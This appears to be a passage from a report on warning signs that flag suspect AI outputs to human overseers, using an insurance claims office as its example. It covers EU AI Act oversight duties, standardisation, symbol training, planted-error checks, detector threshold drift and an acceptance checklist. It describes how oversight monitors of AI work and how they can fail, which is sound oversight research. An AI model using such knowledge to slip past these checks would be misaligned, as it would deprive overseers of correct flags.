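The AI Act's duties to inform overseers apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must also help the deployer, the organisation using the system, to interpret its output. Most of this information stays the same from one output to the next.

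Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. For some remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, as the German engineering association VDE explains.

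These articles specify no icon, colour or signal word, no minimum accuracy for a detector, and no limit on false alarms. Unfamiliar input and overreach could both count as anomalies, but a provider could report them with a triangle, a chart or a line of text. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the related criticism that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

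Another European draft may narrow that gap. It sets out methods for determining whether measures against a risk are effective, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A provider that relied on a warning triangle would then probably need evidence that the triangle works.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web, that most companies now have until December 2027. The European Commission had proposed August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurance office, because the Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not motor claims.

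### Standardise now or wait

The argument for setting a standard now is that habits and products are still forming. Overseers move between employers and often use several vendors' systems in one day. Without coordination, those systems' signs could end up as inconsistent as carmakers' dashboard icons. A vendor that has trained thousands of customers on its own icon has good reason to resist a different one. But no experiment has yet measured how many mistakes AI overseers make when signs differ between products, so this argument rests on analogy.

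A standard begun today would also arrive well after most of the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. SC 42 approved its project on oversight guidance in August 2023, and the draft went to ballot 27 months later. At that pace, a project approved in January 2027 would go to ballot in April 2029.

The argument for waiting to set a standard is that detectors are changing faster than committees work. A fixed sign could outlive its usefulness, as the browser padlock did. Methods for overseeing agents are even less settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes legibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, but reports that the practices and evidence behind them vary considerably in maturity.

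Much of this conflict disappears if committees standardise meanings and test methods before pictures. There is a precedent in ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, in which ISO (2025) defines the elements of information that make an AI system transparent. A similar standard for warning signs could require a vendor to state four things:

- the condition that the sign reports, and the data that the detector compares it with
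- the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, and the cases used to measure them
- the action that the overseer should take
- what the display shows when the check fails

Suppose one vendor uses UNFAMILIAR for claims unlike the model's training data, and another uses it for claims unlike those the office has checked. A standard definition would require one of them to choose another word, whereas standardizing only the sign's appearance would hide the difference. The definition could also stay the same when the detection method changed, provided the new detector passed the same test.

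The weakness of this plan is that vendors will keep inventing icons while the committee writes definitions, as carmakers did with turquoise lamps. The first edition could limit this by recommending an outline and a first word for each condition, setting a date to review both, and leaving the symbol inside the outline open. Overseers who move to a new office would then recognise the outline and the word, and the standard would not fix dots or arrows that may fail their comprehension tests.

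### What training can add

Training reliably helps people learn symbols. *Symbol Training in Past 40 Years* (Ng and Chan, 2007) reviews experiments on road signs, safety symbols and hazard labels, in which training significantly improved comprehension. How well people know the symbols after training varies widely, as it did between Lesch's two experiments.

Short verbal labels taught people symbols at least as well as longer lessons did. In one experiment that Ng and Chan describe, 60 students learned 40 symbols, half of them from a label and half from a label plus an explanation. The explanation made no difference. In another, with 92 people and 41 symbols, the label alone worked best, the explanation came second and a story about an accident came third. The stories may have overloaded people's memories, which is less likely with a set of four signs. Overseers also need an explanation of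 why UNFAMILIAR means setting aside a high confidence figure, because the label doesn't include the reason.

The follow-up tests in the review took place a week or a month after training. They therefore can't show whether an overseer will remember NOT AUTHORISED when it appears for the first time in half a year. The office has to measure that itself, and the way it calculates the gain matters. Ng and Chan advise against percentage change, which flatters signs that started with low scores. They also describe the gain ratio, which is the improvement divided by the room for improvement:

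gain ratio = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

If training raises comprehension of UNFAMILIAR from 20% to 60%, the increase is 200%, but the gain ratio is 40/80, or 50%. If it raises comprehension of NOT CHECKED from 60% to 90%, the increase is only 50%, but the gain ratio is 30/40, or 75%. Training has achieved a larger share of the possible improvement for NOT CHECKED, and UNFAMILIAR still needs another lesson or a better drawing.

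Recognising a sign is also useless if the overseer no longer has the skill to act on it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight depends on, and they call for training, rotation and work that preserves expertise. An adjuster who sees UNFAMILIAR is supposed to assess the claim by hand, which she may not have done for two years. The office could have each adjuster assess five ordinary claims a week without seeing the AI's figure. Comparing the adjusters' figures with the model's would also give the office fresh cases for testing the detector.

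### Checks in service

A sign that passes its tests before launch can still fail later, because the claims, the model or the overseers change. Airport security handles a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether screeners notice. The insurance office could likewise keep planting known errors after its trial of the signs ends.

Suppose 20 overseers each receive five planted errors a month, all with the sign lit. If they check 60 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true checking rate is about 50% to 69%, well above the sign's break-even rate of 39%. Five extra errors among thousands of flags would hardly change how trustworthy the sign seems to each overseer.

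The office also needs to recheck a random sample of unflagged assessments, because planted errors with a lit sign can't show which errors the detector misses. If the office finds three errors in a sample of 500, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate among unflagged assessments is below about 1.6%, so leaving most of them unchecked is still sensible.

To connect these results to daily work, the software should log the model and detector versions, the score, the threshold, the sign shown, whether the overseer opened the evidence, her decision, and any later correction for every assessment. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard, covers logging for monitoring and for detecting substantial changes to a system. If overseers stop opening the evidence while the share of correct flags stays the same, they have probably become habituated. If that share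 has fallen too, the office should check the detector first.

#### When the model changes

A new model version can make a sign appear too often or too rarely, even if the detector still separates good outputs from bad ones as well as before. With the detector that has an AUROC of 0.90, this would happen if an update shifted the scores of all outputs, right and wrong, by half a standard deviation and the office kept the old threshold.

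| Scores after the update | Errors flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 14 of 20 | 98 | 12.5% |
| higher | 17 of 20 | 213 | 7% |
| lower | 10 of 20 | 37 | 22% |

The AUROC is 0.90 in every row, so a vendor could truthfully report that the detector's performance had not changed. Overseers would soon notice 213 false flags. But they might welcome the lower scores, because the queue would be shorter and a larger share of the flags would be real, even though four more errors in every 1,000 assessments would go unmarked.

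The office should therefore keep a set of assessments with known answers, run each new version on it, and reset the threshold before overseers see that version's output. The set needs new cases regularly, or it will stop resembling the claims that arrive. If a vendor can change its model without telling the office, the contract should require notice.

#### Suspending and retiring a sign

The office should suspend a sign if any of these happens:

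- The model or detector has changed and nobody has retested the threshold.
- Checks show that outputs with the sign lit and outputs with it dark now fall on the same side of the error rate at which checking is worthwhile.
- For two months in a row, overseers catch fewer errors per 1,000 assessments than they did before the office had the sign.

When a sign is suspended, the display should show NOT CHECKED until the detector passes again. It must not go blank, because overseers would take that to mean nothing is wrong. The office should also return to its old rate of random checks.

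ISO has withdrawn two arrow signs from its safety register, and their numbers, E005 and E006, remain unused. An AI standard should likewise not reuse a retired sign's picture, since overseers will remember the old meaning long after the committee has deleted it.

### An acceptance checklist

The limits below suit the insurance office, where a check is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 5%. No standards body has adopted them as a set, and an office with costlier errors would need stricter ones.

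| Stage | Accept the sign if |
|---|---|
| detector | in a test with at least 100 known errors, the error rate is above 5% when the sign is lit and below 5% when it is dark, both with 95% confidence |
| meaning | two people who apply the written definition separately to 50 outputs agree on at least 45 |
| form | none of 59 trained overseers confuses it with another sign at its real size and in greyscale |
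| comprehension | at least 114 of 124 newcomers explain it correctly, and no more than two make a critical confusion |
| languages | it passes the comprehension test separately in every country |
| decisions | in a randomised trial, overseers approve fewer wrong outputs, with 95% confidence, and reject at most 2 percentage points more right ones |
| workload | checking every flag on the screen takes no more than a third of a shift |
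| repetition | after three months, overseers check planted errors at a rate within 10 percentage points of the first month's |
| mandate | the software blocks every test action that breaks an exact written rule, and every other mandate flag quotes the user's instruction |
| training | every overseer explains all four signs before starting work and again a month later |
| service | overseers catch more errors per 1,000 assessments than before the office had the sign |
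| model change | the new version meets the detector and workload limits before overseers see its output |
| withdrawal | in a drill, the office replaces the sign with NOT CHECKED within one working day |

A vendor or standards body can test the signs once for many offices, covering their meaning, form, comprehension and languages. Each office has to measure the rest itself, because the results depend on its claims, staff and queue.
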